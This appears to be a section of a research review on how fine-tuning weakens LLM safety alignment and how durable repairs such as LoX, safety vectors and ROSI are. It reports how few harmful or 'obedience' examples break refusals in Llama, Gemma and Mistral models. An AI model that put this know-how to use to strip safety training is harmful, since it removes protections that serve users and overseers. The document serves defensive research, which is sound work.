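There is strong evidence that fine-tuning on harmful data weakens a model's safety alignment. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues needed only 13 examples to break the alignment of Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B with LoRA, but only one of the six training methods they tried, ORPO, worked on Gemma-2-9B. The effects of fine-tuning on harmless data vary even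 more, as Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes showed.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the model was damaged and how it is repaired. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that ten safety examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 reversed the damage from 5,000. Even starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" greatly reduced the attack success rate. Harmless fine-tuning therefore seems to leave intact most of what a model needs to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning may do deeper damage. In *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), models attacked this way struggled to finish a refusal safely even when given its opening words.

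A repair guarantees that the model will resist jailbreaks and further fine-tuning as well as the original did only if it restores the original weights exactly, which would also erase the new skill. Many repairs, including SPECTRA and SafeMERGE, don't restore the weight change that safety training made.

Protecting the repaired part of a model may not help much either. Lee and colleagues found the layer at which replacing a damaged model's activations with the original's restored refusal. They then froze every layer up to that point and repeated the harmful training. With 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell almost to zero in all six models because training disrupted it in the layers above. Freezing helped with very small amounts of harmful data, keeping refusal in Llama-3.1-8B near its original level after ten examples, but not after 25.

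The third premise is the weakest, because models that refuse equally often can differ greatly in how easily they lose that behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained to be safe using probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's activations. Fine-tuning one of these models on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same training. But when at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, the probe-trained model ended up less harmful than the Llama model, by as much as 0.20.

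Added safety can also withstand further fine-tuning better than usual. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate a teacher that had learned safety during pretraining. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the student's ASR by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 for a model with only ordinary safety training. A safety vector made from such a student might also last longer, but they did not test this.

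### LoX

LoX (low-rank extrapolation) tries to make safety harder to lose by enlarging the safety change before anyone fine-tunes the model. If $\Delta W$ is the difference between the aligned and base weights of a matrix, and the columns of $U_k$ are its $k$ strongest output directions, the new weights are

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,U_kU_k^\top\Delta W .$$

Perin and colleagues set $k$ to the smallest number of top directions of $\Delta W$ that, when added alone to the base model, bring its ASR within one point of the aligned model's. Six directions were enough for their main model, a Llama-2-7B that they aligned with DPO on 65,600 preference pairs. They set $\alpha$ to 1.25, which makes the alignment change along those directions 2.25 times its original size.

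How much LoX helps depends on how later training weakens the safety change. If training subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.8 of the original change, the ordinary model keeps 0.2 and the LoX model keeps 1.45. If it removes 80% of whatever change is present, the ordinary model keeps 0.2 and the LoX model keeps 0.45, a much smaller advantage.

The next table shows the ASR on 100 AdvBench requests after full fine-tuning on different data.

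| Data for the later fine-tuning | ASR without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% |
| Ten examples that teach absolute obedience | 84% | 42% |

LoX had little effect on learning the new task. GSM8K accuracy was 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it, and helpfulness after Dolly training was slightly higher with LoX. The last row of the table is less reliable than it looks, because the LoX model's ASR varied widely across three runs (12%, 38% and 77%).

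The benefit was smaller or absent in other settings. On a Llama-2 model aligned with only 22,500 pairs, LoX reduced the ASR after Alpaca training from 69% to 56%, but raised it from 69% to 81% after obedience training. On Mistral-7B, it barely helped after Alpaca training. It also gave no protection on GSM8K at the highest learning rate. The coefficient also matters. With six directions and $\alpha=0.5$, the main model's ASR after obedience training was 98%, higher than without LoX.

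Longer training can weaken this kind of protection. *Panacea* (2025) found that harmful fine-tuning still defeated several defences applied beforehand if it ran for enough steps. Some of LoX's benefit remained in Perin and colleagues' longer runs on Dolly, where the most helpful LoX model had an ASR of 33%, compared with 60% for the most helpful model without LoX.

LoX also made the main model's answers worse before any fine-tuning. On a scale from 1 to 5, helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79, factual accuracy from 2.50 to 2.33 and depth from 1.77 to 1.51. With $\alpha=1.5$ the main model began to write nonsense, and one Mistral model did so at 1.25, so Perin and colleagues used 0.5 for that model. They did not measure over-refusal, which could account for part of the lost helpfulness.

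Their explanation is that fine-tuning counteracts the strongest directions of the alignment change. As evidence, they show that these directions account for a smaller share of a model's total change from base after fine-tuning. For the ten strongest directions in the main model, the share fell from 0.39 to 0.22. But the share would fall even if fine-tuning did not affect these directions, because changes in other directions make the total larger. An increase of about 78% in the length of the total change would be enough to produce this drop. A comparison with random directions, enlarged by the same amount, would be a better test.

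A repaired model could get similar protection from a scaling coefficient larger than the repair needs, which would leave a margin against later damage. ROSI's results on Llama-2 support the general idea, because the edit worked better before fine-tuning than after it. However, LoX and ROSI both edited models that had not yet lost their safety. A larger coefficient could also increase over-refusal.

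### How safety fades and returns in later training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of why some safety fades faster. They divide the effect of each training step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current behaviour and tends to reverse it. In the simplest case, the rebound force at one position in the answer is

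$$F=-p\sum_i a_i^2+(1-p)\sum_i b_i^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the answer will turn out safe, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the probabilities of the next token $i$ among safe and unsafe answers. A negative value pushes towards less safety.

If $p=0.9$ and every safe answer begins with the same token, the first term is −0.9. If the safe answers are split equally among ten first tokens, it is −0.09. The theory therefore predicts that a model with a single stock refusal will lose its safety faster than one with varied refusals.

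Huang, Chen and Dong gave base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B safety training of varying diversity, then fine-tuned them on either harmful data or Alpaca. Among models at the same level of safety, those with less varied safety training lost that safety faster on both kinds of data. This is a concern for repairs such as TRACE, whose patch learned one fixed refusal sentence.

They also found that models relearn an earlier behaviour faster than they first learned it, even after later training has hidden it. To make the comparison fair, they started the relearning from checkpoints with roughly the same safety score as the original model. The more safety training a model received in the first stage, the faster it regained safety in the third. The same happened with harmful behaviour, so a model that has been misaligned and then repaired by training may be easier to misalign again.

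It is unclear whether this carries over to weight arithmetic. Training on refusals may cover up harmful behaviour but leave traces of it in the weights. Subtracting a harm vector could remove some of those traces, but any that the vector misses would remain. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data, and the experiments test its predictions without measuring the two forces directly.

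*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another risk in harmless data. A model that learns to answer harmless requests it initially refused can also start answering harmful ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness on AdvBench was 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless examples, 2.82 after training on harmless examples chosen to provoke refusals, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful examples.

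The effect was larger when training had to overcome more refusal. Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 examples, keeping the answers identical but rewording the questions. The model initially refused 6% of the questions in the mildest version and 88% in the strongest. After training, its harmfulness was 1.07 with the mildest version and 2.03 with the strongest. The effect was much weaker when the model could learn to ignore a superficial cue in the questions instead of becoming less likely to refuse in general.

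A repair that makes a model refuse more harmless questions, as Lowet and Kurzeja's adapter did, therefore also makes it more likely that the next owner's ordinary data will train against its refusals. A few of these refused questions in a large dataset may do little harm, since most of the effect appeared only when they made up more than 70% of the data.

### Fine-tuning a repaired model again

There appears to be no published study that repairs a damaged model by weight arithmetic, fine-tunes it again and then measures its safety. Experiments on harmful fine-tuning usually do the steps in a different order. In *NLSR* (2024), for example, the harmful training comes before the repair.

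In the closest experiment, which repairs the model by training, Zhang, Li and colleagues alternated harmful training and safety training for five rounds on Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful training became somewhat less effective with repetition, but so did the safety training, and the model lost a little general ability. They compared the model's safety at the end of each stage, so their result doesn't conflict with Huang, Chen and Dong's finding that a behaviour returns faster the second time.

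A direct experiment could work as follows:

1. Fine-tune an aligned model on harmless data that weaken its refusals, such as Alpaca.
2. Repair it with a safety vector, choosing the coefficient so that it matches the original model on ASR and over-refusal.
3. Fine-tune the repaired model on new data, and measure its ASR every few steps.
4. Repeat the last step with harmless instructions, mathematics problems and a small set of harmful examples, using several random seeds for each.

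The repaired model should be compared with a model that learned the same task from data mixed with enough safety examples to keep its refusals. The original aligned model is a weaker control. It never learned the task, so any difference could come from task training instead of the repair. The experimenter should match the two models on task skill, attack success rate and over-refusal, then fine-tune both again on the same data. If the repaired model lost its refusals faster, weight arithmetic would have produced less durable safety than ordinary training.

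Matching the models on ASR alone would not be enough, because two models at 0% could assign very different probabilities to a refusal. The experimenter could compare those probabilities too. It would also be useful to include the first dataset again in the second fine-tune, because the repaired model has already been trained on it and may change very little. If its refusals still disappeared quickly, the repair would have to be reapplied after every update, even when the new data resemble the old.
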